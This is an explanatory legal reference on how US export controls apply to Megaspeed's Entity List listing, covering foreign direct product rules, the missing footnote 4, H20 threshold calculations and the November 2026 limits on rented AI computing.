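Suppose a power supply fails in one of Speedmatrix's servers in Johor, and the company orders a replacement from a manufacturer in California. The part is not on the Commerce Control List, so before 23 November the manufacturer could normally have sent it without a license.

If the part was on a plane to Malaysia when the rule took effect, delivery could go ahead. The manufacturer needs a license if the part was still in a warehouse, even if Speedmatrix had already paid for it, or if it left on a ship that will not arrive until 28 December.

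Other parts might once have qualified for a license exception, which lets exporters ship certain controlled goods without applying for a license. One exception covers one-for-one replacement of faulty parts. Most exceptions do not apply to sales to listed companies, so the manufacturer could not count on using this one.

The rule would still apply if the data center's landlord placed the order, because Speedmatrix would still be the end user. Ignorance of Speedmatrix's involvement would not be a complete defense for the manufacturer, because BIS can impose civil penalties for unintentional violations. Willful violations are crimes that carry up to 20 years in prison.

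Since the listing, Nvidia too has needed a license to send Megaspeed any parts or replacements that are subject to the EAR.

### Example: a server that changes hands in Malaysia

Suppose a company in Johor sells Speedmatrix a used server built in California. The server stays in Malaysia, and neither company is American. The seller still needs a license from BIS, because the server is subject to the EAR due to its US origin and the sale is an in-country transfer to a new user.

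If the server contains advanced AI chips, the seller also needs a license under the rule of 19 November. That rule covers advanced chips and related items, and officials review applications under it case by case. The listing adds a presumption of denial and requires a license even for a server without AI chips.

The listing requires a license when a listed company is the buyer, an intermediate recipient, the final recipient or the end user. Seller is not one of these roles. The table applies this rule to other things Speedmatrix might do with a server subject to the EAR.

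| What happens to the server | License needed because of the listing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speedmatrix transfers it to MSFusion | Yes | MSFusion is also on the list |
| Speedmatrix sells it to an unrelated Malaysian company | No | The recipient is not on the list |
| Speedmatrix moves it to another Malaysian data center and uses it as before | No | The user and use have not changed |
| Speedmatrix moves it to its own rack in Thailand | Yes | This is a reexport to a listed company |
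| Speedmatrix sends it to the United States for repair | No | Shipping to the United States is not an export or reexport |
| The repairer sends it back | Yes | This is an export to a listed company |

Even if the answer is "no", another part of the regulations may require a license. For example, the rule of 19 November would normally require one if Speedmatrix sold servers with advanced chips to an unrelated Malaysian company. That rule, rather than the listing, could therefore make it hard for Speedmatrix to sell its most valuable equipment.

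These examples apply only if the server is subject to the EAR. That is less certain for equipment made outside the United States, because the seven entries lack footnote 4, which would have applied a broader foreign direct product rule.

### Chips already installed

Megaspeed can keep using equipment that it acquired legally, because Entity List controls apply when goods move to a listed company or change hands. The listing does not require Megaspeed to switch off, return or surrender the chips it already has.

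Megaspeed will have a harder time keeping that equipment running. Data center GPUs fail regularly under heavy use, and a large fleet needs a steady supply of replacement parts. Megaspeed can take parts from idle machines or buy them from sources outside US jurisdiction, but without licenses it will probably lose capacity over time.

Repair work that involves no new parts is less restricted. A technician in Johor can reconnect a loose cable or fit a power supply that Speedmatrix already owns. But software and technical information are items under the EAR, so a supplier would need a license to send Speedmatrix an unpublished repair manual or firmware available only to customers. Software that anyone can download is generally outside the regulations.

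BIS has sometimes softened these effects for companies with a lot of equipment in use. Soon after listing the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 2019, it issued a temporary general license that let suppliers support existing networks and phones. The reported terms of the Megaspeed rule include relief only for goods in transit.

The EAR forbid anyone to use, store, finance or service an item subject to the regulations if they know that an export violation has occurred in connection with it. If investigators established that Megaspeed's headquarters was really in China, many of its past chip deliveries would have needed licenses. The company, its landlords and its repair contractors could then break the law by using, storing or servicing those chips once they knew. The listing alone does not mean they know of a violation, because BIS cited only a risk.

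BIS advises that any transaction with a listed company carries a "red flag", a warning sign that an exporter should look into before going ahead. Under the regulations, knowing about a violation includes being aware that one is highly likely, and a company cannot protect itself by avoiding the facts. A contractor asked to repair a rack of H200 servers would be wise to find out who sold them to Megaspeed, when they arrived and whether the serial numbers match the invoices.

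### Rentals, payments and other services

The listing does not stop Megaspeed from renting out computing power, which BIS addressed separately in its rule of 19 November.

The Entity List also differs from the Treasury's financial sanctions, which can freeze a company's assets and prohibit most business with it. Megaspeed can still pay its rent, buy electricity and hire lawyers, and Speedmatrix could repay Apex's deposits without an export license. A bank may still close the account of a company under criminal investigation, but the listing does not require it to.

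### Unlisted subsidiaries and the 50 percent rule

A license requirement for a listed company has traditionally not extended to its subsidiaries unless they were also named on the list, according to Linklaters' *Commerce Department Enhances Entity List Restrictions*.

BIS changed this on 29 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. The listed companies' stakes count together, so if Megaspeed owned 30 percent of a joint venture and Apex owned 20 percent, the venture would be covered.

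The Affiliates Rule, or 50 percent rule, was in force for only six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 as part of the trade truce with China. Shortly before the suspension was due to end, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date to 10 January 2027. The rule was therefore not in force when BIS listed Megaspeed on 23 November 2026.

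For now, the listing covers only the seven companies that BIS named, which leaves out at least three of Megaspeed's subsidiaries. A supplier can sell an ordinary office computer to one of these subsidiaries without a license if the computer is for that subsidiary. If the subsidiary is ordering on behalf of Speedmatrix, Speedmatrix is the end user and the supplier needs a license. Selling advanced AI chips to an unlisted subsidiary may still require a license because of the destination country or the buyer's ownership.

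BIS could have avoided this gap by naming every subsidiary. It may not have known about them all, or may have had evidence about only some. If the suspension ends in January, the rule will automatically cover any subsidiary that Megaspeed owns at least half of. BIS has said it will consider public comments in future rulemaking, so the rule could return in a different form.

Even the full 50 percent rule would not cover some related companies. It extends restrictions only to companies that listed companies own, so Apex's listing would not affect its parent, Alibaba. The rule also would not cover a new company owned directly by whoever controls Swiftdata, because no listed company would hold the shares. Officials would have to find that company and list it separately, the kind of continual updating that CSIS considers necessary.

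### How a company gets off the list

A listed company can write to the chair of the End-User Review Committee and ask to be removed or to have its entry changed. BIS estimates that a request takes 15 hours to prepare, though a company facing Megaspeed's unresolved questions would probably need much longer.

The committee looks at whether a company poses a significant risk. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), published that November, removed one company in China and deleted six aliases from another company's entry. The bureau explained that it had reviewed additional information and concluded that they did not pose a significant risk.

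Apex would therefore have to persuade every department on the committee, because removal must be unanimous, that it was unlikely to divert chips in future. Repeating that it has never done so would not be enough, but it could perhaps disclose its contracts and give up its claim on Speedmatrix's equipment. Megaspeed's promised count of its GPUs could help show where the chips are, but officials would probably also want to know who controls Swiftdata and who has been using the computing power. The departments are unlikely to agree to remove Megaspeed while the criminal investigation is open.

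A request for a smaller change may be more likely to succeed. For example, PT Megaspeed International could ask BIS to correct its entry if it is an Indonesian company that officials wrongly listed in Malaysia. The correction would help suppliers identify the company but would not remove the license requirement.

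## Whether the listing covers chips made outside the United States

The seven entries cover "all items subject to the EAR", according to the rule as quoted by Bot Mutiny, so they apply only to goods over which the United States claims export jurisdiction. A server built in California clearly qualifies. Nvidia's chips are a harder case because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them in Taiwan, and a supplier can ship them to Malaysia without them entering the United States.

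Hours after BIS filed the rule, a former US official argued that it would do nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying Nvidia chips. BIS disagreed, and it has the stronger case on the advanced chips Megaspeed is known for buying. But the former official's criticism holds for weaker chips and much of the other equipment in a data center.

### The two rules for foreign-made goods

A chip made in Taiwan normally contains too little controlled US content to be subject to the EAR on that basis, since the threshold is usually 25 percent of the chip's value. US jurisdiction over it therefore depends on a foreign direct product rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out several of these rules. Each has one test for the product and another for its destination or the companies involved, and a chip must meet both to be covered.

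A good meets the first part of the product test if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment, including testing machines, is itself a direct product of such technology. Nvidia's chips qualify on both grounds, since its engineers design them largely with American software and TSMC's factories rely on American machines. Most other modern chips qualify on at least one.

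Two of the rules matter for Megaspeed. Whether the advanced computing rule, in paragraph (h), applies depends on the chip. The footnote 4 rule, in paragraph (e)(2), applies only if BIS has put that footnote on the company's entry.

| | Advanced computing rule | Footnote 4 rule |
|---|---|---|
| US technology or software that counts | 19 classifications | 18 of the same 19 |
| Goods covered | Chips under 3A090, computers under 4A090, ".z" products that contain such chips, and some related technology | Any good that meets the technology test |
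| Destination or companies | Any destination in the world, since January 2025 | Any destination, if a company with the footnote is involved |
| What the supplier must know | Where the good is going | That such a company is involved |

The two rules use almost the same technology test and differ mainly in which goods they cover. The advanced computing rule covers only advanced chips and closely related goods, while the footnote 4 rule has no such limit. A December 2024 chart from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the goods covered by footnote 1, an older mark that BIS first used for Huawei, as "any item". Footnote 4 works the same way but counts two more classifications of US technology and software, both for encryption.

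A company is "involved" under footnote 4 if it is a party to the deal, whether as the buyer, an intermediate recipient, the final recipient or the end user. It is also involved if the good is going into equipment that it makes, buys or orders, so the rule can apply to suppliers further back in the supply chain. If Speedmatrix had the footnote and ordered a server from a Taiwanese manufacturer, a Korean company that knowingly sold the manufacturer memory chips for that server could need a US license, even if it had never dealt with Speedmatrix.

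### Chris McGuire's argument

Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council, wrote on X on the evening of 23 November that the listing had "ZERO effect" because Commerce had not applied the foreign direct product rule to Megaspeed or its subsidiaries. Since all of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, he argued, "this rule does not ban the shipment of Nvidia chips to Megaspeed." Raw Story quotes his posts at length in *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026).

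The word "all" is a slight overstatement, because TSMC began making wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in October 2025. But most of Nvidia's output still comes from Taiwan, so this barely weakens the argument.

McGuire offered two explanations for the missing footnote and said that "both are bad." The first, which he called generous, was that Commerce wanted to look strong and overlooked a drafting error. He took that as a sign of incompetence. The second was that someone had weakened the listing on purpose, though he said he did not know why Commerce would do that.

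He also acknowledged that the country-wide rule of 19 November already required a license to send chips to Malaysia. This is a problem for his argument because that rule applies only to items subject to the EAR. If it covers Taiwanese-made Nvidia chips, those chips are also among the "items subject to the EAR" in Megaspeed's entry.

### Why the listing covers advanced chips

BIS spokesperson Thomas Wackman said that exporting advanced chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful "even if the chips are produced outside the United States", according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*. Such exports are unlawful only without a license. A Commerce official said the entries needed no separate provision on foreign-made goods because existing rules already gave BIS authority over advanced chips abroad.

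The official was referring to the advanced computing rule, whose scope has changed over time. The version BIS dates to 1 November 2024 covered foreign-made advanced chips going to certain groups of countries, including China, or to companies anywhere with headquarters in China or a Chinese ultimate parent. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were not in those groups. Under that version, a Taiwanese-made Blackwell chip going to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent would have been outside the EAR. An Entity List entry without footnote 4 would not have covered it, so McGuire's objection would have been largely correct.

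In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote paragraph (h) through its *AI Diffusion Rule*, the Biden administration's plan for licensing AI chips worldwide. The change made foreign-made advanced chips subject to the EAR regardless of destination, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains.

In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, which left exporters unsure how much of the older system still applied. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes this confusion over sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad. BIS later confirmed that these sales still needed a license. Exporters had similar reason to wonder whether paragraph (h) applied worldwide, since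 it came from the same unenforced rule.

On 19 November 2026, BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide reach of paragraph (h), according to Morrison Foerster. When BIS listed Megaspeed four days later, advanced chips made in Taiwan were therefore subject to the EAR whatever their destination, including Malaysia and Singapore.

The general instruction at the start of section 734.9 supports BIS's reading, although paragraph (h) refers exporters to the license requirements for advanced chips in another part of the regulations and does not mention the Entity List. Under that instruction, once a foreign-made good is subject to the EAR, the exporter must separately work out which license requirements apply, considering the end user among other factors. The Entity List is a set of requirements based on the end user. No court appears to have ruled on the question.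 After Wackman's statement, a supplier would struggle to argue that it did not know BIS's position.

The listing has a stricter review policy than the country-wide rule, and it also applies when one of the seven companies takes delivery in a country that rule doesn't cover, such as Japan.

### How earlier listings used footnote 4

McGuire wrote that Commerce had applied the foreign direct product rule to every other Chinese company it listed over access to AI chips. The closest comparison is Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security listed 16 companies in the Sophgo case, 14 in China and two in Singapore, and gave all 16 footnote 4. Apart from that footnote and a reference to paragraph (e)(2), their entries match Megaspeed's, including the license requirement and review policy.

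The reasons for the two listings differ more. News outlets reported in 2024 that TSMC had made chips for Sophgo that matched one found in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. BIS wrote that the 16 companies supported the development of advanced chips for Chinese weapons and surveillance, supplied Chinese public security users, and posed a risk of diverting goods to Huawei. It cited only the first of these reasons for footnote 4.

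BIS is concerned about the diversion of existing chips and has not accused Megaspeed of developing any. Diversion was also a concern with Sophgo, but BIS did not give it as the reason for the footnote.

Two earlier rounds of listings fit the same pattern. In October 2022, according to the Federal Register, BIS extended its controls on foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese entities already on the list. This was the origin of footnote 4. A year later, according to Mondaq, BIS added 13 Chinese entities involved in developing AI and restricted chip factories worldwide from supplying them. A chip designer depends on a factory to make its products, so cutting off that factory stops the designer's business. Megaspeed instead buys finished machines, the most important of which BIS can block under paragraph (h).

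McGuire's comparison is therefore accurate for these cases, but they involved a different problem. The 14 Sophgo companies in China already needed a license under paragraph (h) to receive foreign-made advanced chips, so for them footnote 4 mainly added control over other foreign-made items. The comparison does show that BIS saw a use for footnote 4 even where paragraph (h) already applied.

BIS's reply suggests a third explanation for the omission, that officials considered footnote 4 unnecessary. This fits the published reason for the listing, which mentions only "advanced computing commodities". Officials may also have wanted to limit the effect on Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. Footnote 4 would have cut Apex off from many ordinary foreign-made electronics while the administration was trying to avoid angering China. No direct evidence supports that motive or the deliberate weakening that McGuire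 suggested.

### Calculating whether the H20 is an advanced chip

Paragraph (h) does not cover chips below the 3A090 thresholds, a gap that Shilov (2026) points out in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Nvidia's H20 is a useful test case because Nvidia designed it for China after BIS tightened the thresholds in October 2023.

The following calculation is this reference's own and uses Nvidia's published figures. The H20 performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, so its total processing performance (TPP) is:

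296 × 8 = 2,368

The chip is a slowed-down version of the H100 and has the same area, about 814 square millimeters. Its performance density is therefore:

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's TPP is just over 1 percent below the 2,400 minimum for 3A090 at that density, and its density is about 9 percent below the 3.2 minimum at its TPP. The chip is therefore outside both 3A090.a and 3A090.b. Morrison Foerster lists no change to these thresholds among the main changes made on 19 November, but this conclusion would need checking again if BIS had altered them.

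A chip can be outside 3A090 and still need a license. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send H20s to China and other D:5 countries, or to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in one of them. Nvidia disclosed the order in a securities filing and said the government was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The government began granting licenses for sales to China that August.

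This order would cover Apex because its parent is Chinese. It would cover Speedmatrix only if that company's ultimate parent were also Chinese, and it is not publicly known who controls the group. The order was addressed to Nvidia, so it did not directly bind a reseller that already had H20s in stock.

### Three shipments to Speedmatrix

Suppose Speedmatrix orders chips for a data center in Johor, and its ultimate parent is not Chinese. The table shows whether the supplier would need a license because of the listing, and whether footnote 4 would have changed the answer.

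| Shipment | Subject to the EAR? | License needed because of the listing? | With footnote 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chip, shipped from Taiwan | Yes, under paragraph (h) | Yes | Yes |
| H20, shipped from Taiwan | Generally no | Generally no | Yes |
| H20 made in Taiwan, shipped from the United States | Yes, because it is in the United States | Yes | Yes |

BIS is right about this shipment and McGuire is wrong, because the Blackwell chip is far above the thresholds. A GB300 rack delivers 180 petaflops of dense 16-bit computing across 72 chips, which gives each chip a TPP of about 40,000. That is more than eight times the 4,800 at which any chip falls under 3A090.a.

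McGuire is right that the listing does not cover an H20 shipped directly from Taiwan. The H20 meets the technology test in paragraph (h), but it is not an advanced chip, and the entry has no footnote that would bring it under the EAR another way. The country-wide rule does not cover it either, because that rule is also limited to advanced chips and related items. The Commerce official's claim of authority over all AI chips abroad is therefore too broad if it includes chips like the H20.

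The listing affects even weaker chips, so "zero effect" is an exaggeration. In the third shipment, the H20 would need a license because of the listing even if it were only being transferred between planes in Los Angeles.

Speedmatrix bought many of its servers from Aivres in California, and the listing would now cover a shipment from California, whatever chips the servers contained. But server makers also have factories in Asia, so a supplier could avoid the license requirement for H20 servers by building and shipping them there.

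The second answer is "generally no" rather than "no" because of a separate rule for supercomputers. If a supplier knew that Speedmatrix would send its H20s to a supercomputer in China, paragraph (i) of section 734.9 could make them subject to the EAR, and the listing would then apply. This narrows the gap in coverage for the diversion that BIS fears most, but the rule is hard to enforce because a buyer planning to send chips to China has a strong reason to hide the plan from the supplier.

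The gap is also narrower for chips from little-known designers. BIS requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a, unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized" or the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. The 19 November rule reduced the ways to overcome this presumption. Nvidia is an approved designer, so the presumption does not apply to its H20.

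### Other equipment that footnote 4 would have covered

Footnote 4, which the listing lacks, would have covered more than chips like the H20. An AI data center also needs ordinary processors, memory, storage drives, network cards and switches, many of them made in Asia. These goods can be designed with American software or made in factories with American machines even if they aren't advanced chips. Most would have needed a license under footnote 4, but a supplier can generally still ship them to Speedmatrix from Taiwan or South Korea.

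Paragraph (h) covers the whole of a complete AI system such as a GB300 rack. The rack contains processors and network equipment as well as 72 advanced chips, but BIS treats it as an advanced computer under 4A090. The footnote would have mattered more for equipment bought separately, such as the US$22 million of non-Nvidia components that Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary agreed to buy for its Bangkok data center.

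It would also have made Megaspeed's existing machines harder to maintain. The company needs a license for a replacement GB300 chip wherever it comes from. It can probably still buy a foreign-made network card or storage drive without a license, provided the part does not pass through the United States or contain too much controlled US content. Access to these parts is worth more to Megaspeed than their price suggests, because an expensive rack can stand idle when a fairly cheap part is missing.

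Suppliers may struggle to tell which parts are subject to the EAR. BIS publishes a model certificate that manufacturers can use to state whether a product would come under a foreign direct product rule if it went to certain places or companies. The certificate is optional, and BIS does not accept it in place of a company's other checks. A cautious supplier may refuse to deal with Megaspeed at all, which would give the listing a wider effect than its wording requires.

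### How useful weaker chips would be to Megaspeed

The H20 is a poor substitute for the chips Megaspeed has been buying. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), it is about 15 percent as fast as an H100 and about 6 percent as fast as a GB300 chip. Matching the 17,544 GB300 chips that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 would take about 296,000 H20s.

H20s reportedly cost about $12,000 each in 2024, so that many would cost about $3.6 billion, compared with $787 million for the GB300s. Nvidia rates the H20 at 400 watts, so the chips alone would draw about 118 megawatts, more than the 96 megawatts that Megaspeed leased from YTL. The GB300 racks would need about 30 megawatts. Training a large AI model on H20s would therefore be expensive, and the extra links between so many chips would slow the work further.

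TPP understates the H20's value for running trained models. To produce each new piece of text, a chip must read much of the model from memory, and memory speed is often the main limit on how fast it can work. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and reads about 4 terabytes a second, compared with 80 gigabytes and about 3.35 terabytes a second for the most powerful H100. For some customers running a chatbot, an H20 could therefore be nearly as useful as an H100, or better.

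Megaspeed would have another reason to consider H20s. The new controls on renting computing power to Chinese companies apply to data centers that use advanced chips, and the H20 does not count as one. A data center with only H20s could therefore probably serve a large Chinese customer without the license that a Blackwell data center would need.

But demand might be limited, because a Chinese company that can get the much faster H200 at home has less reason to rent H20s in Malaysia. Supply could also be a problem. Nvidia says it no longer sells to Megaspeed, and news reports in August 2025 said Nvidia had told its suppliers to stop work on the H20, so Megaspeed would probably have to buy from resellers.

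Gaming cards are another possibility, because they can have a TPP of almost 4,800, twice the H20's, without falling under 3A090. But they have much less memory and slower links than the H20, and Nvidia's software license has long barred most data center use. They could support a small rental business, but not one like Megaspeed's.

The gap in the listing could therefore help Megaspeed keep its existing machines running and perhaps rent out weaker chips for running models. It would not let the company replace its supply of Blackwell chips, which had drawn investigators' attention.

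### Whether BIS could add the footnote later

In its reply to McGuire, BIS defended the rule as written and announced no correction. It could still add footnote 4, but the procedure would probably depend on why the footnote was missing.

If the End-User Review Committee had approved the footnote but someone left it out of the published text, BIS could issue a correction. The issue of the Federal Register that carried the Sophgo listing also included a Commerce correction to a technology supply chain rule, which had accidentally omitted instructions for updating part of the regulations.

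If the committee never approved the footnote, adding it would probably count as modifying the entries, which requires a unanimous vote, as removing them does. A single department could then block the change, even if the others agreed with McGuire.

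## Country-wide licenses, limits on rented computing and bills in Congress

An Entity List entry covers the companies it names, so an owner can easily get around it by forming another company. They can register one in Singapore within days for a few hundred dollars. BIS then has to notice the company, gather evidence, win a committee vote and publish a rule. For Megaspeed this took about two years from the start of the investigation, while the group imported billions of dollars of chips.

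Controls by country or by use apply whether or not a company is on the Entity List. If every buyer in Malaysia needs a license for advanced AI chips, a company formed last week needs one too, and officials can ask who owns it before the chips ship. The drawback is that honest buyers must also apply and wait. The rule of 19 November 2026 introduced one control by country and one by use. Over the previous year, even the existing control on Chinese-owned buyers had been in doubt.

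### The gap after May 2025

*More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists the worldwide license requirement for Chinese-owned companies among the 2023 measures against circumvention. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 rearranged the regulations and moved the requirement for some chips to a different section, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

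In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but did not formally replace it. Compliance staff at distributors and server makers began asking whether the older requirement had also lapsed, since it was now part of the unenforced rule.

On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. It alleged that the administration had left Chinese companies free to buy the most advanced chips. On Sunday 31 May, BIS published guidance that companies "must continue to obtain an export license" if the end user or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The word "continue" implied that the requirement had never lapsed.

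Officials disagreed about whether that was true. BIS said it had enforced the requirement continuously since 2023. Other officials feared that Chinese companies had been able to buy Blackwell servers legally through foreign subsidiaries, according to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*. Chris McGuire, who later criticized the Megaspeed listing, wrote that Chinese companies had been buying the chips "very likely at scale". Reuters cited one unnamed chip industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands had been exported. On 2 June, Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim accused the administration of letting the chips reach Chinese companies through outdated rules.

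BIS has the better argument about the text of its rules. In January 2026, in the middle of the disputed year, it wrote that it "maintains a presumption of denial" for advanced chips going to Chinese-owned companies outside China. That policy makes sense only if the sales needed a license. But suppliers may still have misunderstood the requirement, and officials may have failed to enforce it. The weekend guidance suggests that some suppliers did not know a license was required.

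The guidance did not require data centers to switch off chips they had received during that year, or stop anyone from servicing them. It also did not cover buyers with no Chinese parent, or Chinese companies that rented chips. As far as public records show, Megaspeed had no Chinese parent, and Alibaba rented chips instead of buying them.

### A 132-page rule

BIS released its interim final rule on 16 November 2026, four days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) links the two events, and McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) points to suspicions that Megaspeed sold remote access to Chinese companies. The scandal may have hastened the rule, but officials can't have written all 132 pages in four days, and Wiley Rein's lawyers described the rule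 as long-awaited.

An "interim final" rule takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual notice and comment, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). People can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS can then revise the rule or keep it as is. The rule uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", to describe the same chips that earlier rules described as "AI", because an executive order changed the government's term.

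### Licenses for five countries

Suppliers now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. BIS reviews applications case by case. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This should make it easier to respond if buyers move their orders to a neighboring country.

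Companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States are excluded from the country-wide license requirement. An American cloud company can therefore keep shipping chips to its data center in Johor without applying for a license for each shipment, as long as someone files the required reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exclusion lifts only the country-wide requirement. A Chinese-owned company in California, such as Aivres, would still need a license to take delivery of chips at its own site in Malaysia, under the separate requirement for Chinese-owned companies.

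### The limit on rented computing

The same rule restricts rentals through a license requirement on the movement or transfer of chips. A supplier needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The rule does not declare rentals to be exports, although some news summaries describe it that way. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing over a network was outside its regulations, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the new rule as narrowing that position without completely reversing it.

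The restriction depends on where a data center's customers are headquartered, so a data center in Japan or Germany is covered if it serves enough Chinese companies. CyberScoop reported instead that the restriction covers data centers in embargoed countries.

The control also applies after the sale. If an operator buys chips for Malaysian customers and a year later rents them to a Chinese company, the change of use can count as an in-country transfer even though the chips have not moved. The operator would need a license once the Chinese company's share passed the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the operator was not involved in the original export.

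"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the combined total processing performance of the chips. BIS counts "linked" data centers together, meaning sites that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer across them. An operator with separate systems in Johor and Bangkok may be able to count them separately.

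BIS is less clear about how to count customers, referring in one passage to computing for "companies" and in another to "an entity". If the limit applies to each customer, a data center could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a license. If it applies to all customers together, the second company would put the data center over the limit. Operators have good reason to ask BIS which it means before the comment period closes.

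BIS exempted computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos on social media, if the operator meets reporting requirements. The exemption might cover some of Alibaba's shopping business, but not training a general AI model on the same chips.

### How many chips the threshold allows

The following conversion is this reference's own. The most powerful H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is:

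12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The limit of about 760 H100s equals 95 servers with eight chips each, which would draw roughly one megawatt. Megaspeed leased 96 times as much power from YTL in a single agreement. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but calculates at the same speed, so its limit is also about 760. A rack of 72 GB300 chips has a TPP of at least 2.88 million, so a data center could rent out at most four such racks.

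Such a cluster is still useful. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training V3, its December 2024 model, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The same job would take about five months on 760 H100s. Training a leading model in 2026 takes far more computing, so the threshold allows enough for small developers and for running finished models, but not for training at the frontier.

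Alibaba's recorded dealings with Megaspeed were much larger. One agreement with Apex was for 44,820 petaflops of computing. If that figure is for 16-bit calculations, as the match with Speedmatrix's order of 249 racks suggests, that agreement alone was about 60 times the threshold.

### The deadline for existing services

Operators that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests BIS would cut an operator off from new chips, a serious penalty for a business that must keep replacing them. The deadline falls four weeks after comments close, so operators can't count on BIS revising the threshold first.

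Older rentals may also carry some legal risk. Morrison Foerster writes that, in the rule, BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. If BIS brought an enforcement case based on those assertions, the supplier or operator would probably cite the 2009 opinion in its defense.

If Megaspeed's group still rents Apex more computing than the threshold allows, it faces the same deadline. Its application would be unlikely to succeed, because both companies are now on the Entity List and officials already suspect them of diversion.

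### Two hypothetical sales

Suppose a server maker in California receives two orders, each for 100 servers with eight H100s apiece. The server maker knows that both buyers plan to install the servers in Johor and rent all 800 chips to one company in Shanghai. One buyer is Megaspeed, and the other is a Malaysian company formed last month, with a Malaysian owner and no connection to any listed company. Each order's 800 chips have a combined TPP of 12.64 million, just over the threshold.

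| Control | Sale to Megaspeed | Sale to the new company | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | License needed | Does not apply | Presumption of denial |
| Five-country requirement | License needed | License needed | Case by case |
| Remote-access control | License needed | License needed | Case by case |

The November rule changes little for the Megaspeed order. The server maker would have to overcome the presumption of denial regardless of what the other two controls required. Unlike the rule, the listing also covers ordinary goods.

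Without the rule, the server maker could have shipped the chips to the new company without a license. The five-country requirement is the more dependable of the rule's two controls because it applies whatever the buyer says about its customers, while the remote-access control depends on what the supplier knows. If the new company falsely claimed that all its customers were Malaysian, the server maker would still have to apply for a license, and officials could still ask why a month-old company needed 800 H100s.

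The remote-access control matters more when the country requirement does not apply. If the data center were in Japan, the new company's supplier would need a license only because of the customer in Shanghai. The same would be true in Johor if the buyer were an American cloud company. If either buyer rented only 700 H100s to that customer, the total would be about 11.1 million TPP, and neither control would require a license.

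A country-wide license requirement in force from 2024 would have changed the Megaspeed case more than listing Megaspeed alone earlier. Suppliers would have had to apply to BIS for a license for every shipment of advanced chips to Speedmatrix, including the GB300s that arrived in November 2025. BIS might have approved some applications, but it would have had a record of what it had allowed and where the chips were supposed to be, instead of having to reconstruct the purchases afterwards.

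### Enforcement, choice of countries and cost

Requiring a license does not let officials track a chip after delivery. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) argues that Commerce has not shown how much more licensing would achieve than better enforcement of the existing controls. The rack that ended up in Shanghai supports that objection, because Gigabyte says it shipped the rack to Malaysia with an export license.

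BIS will also have more applications to review, under a rule that it must enforce but that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan. This arrangement does not make the rule unworkable.

The US government is relying more on companies and other countries to check for violations. Chip exporters, data centers and foreign factories must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Bureau of Industry and Security officials wrote that the Commerce Department would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. These threats may make governments more cooperative, but they do not increase the number of inspectors.

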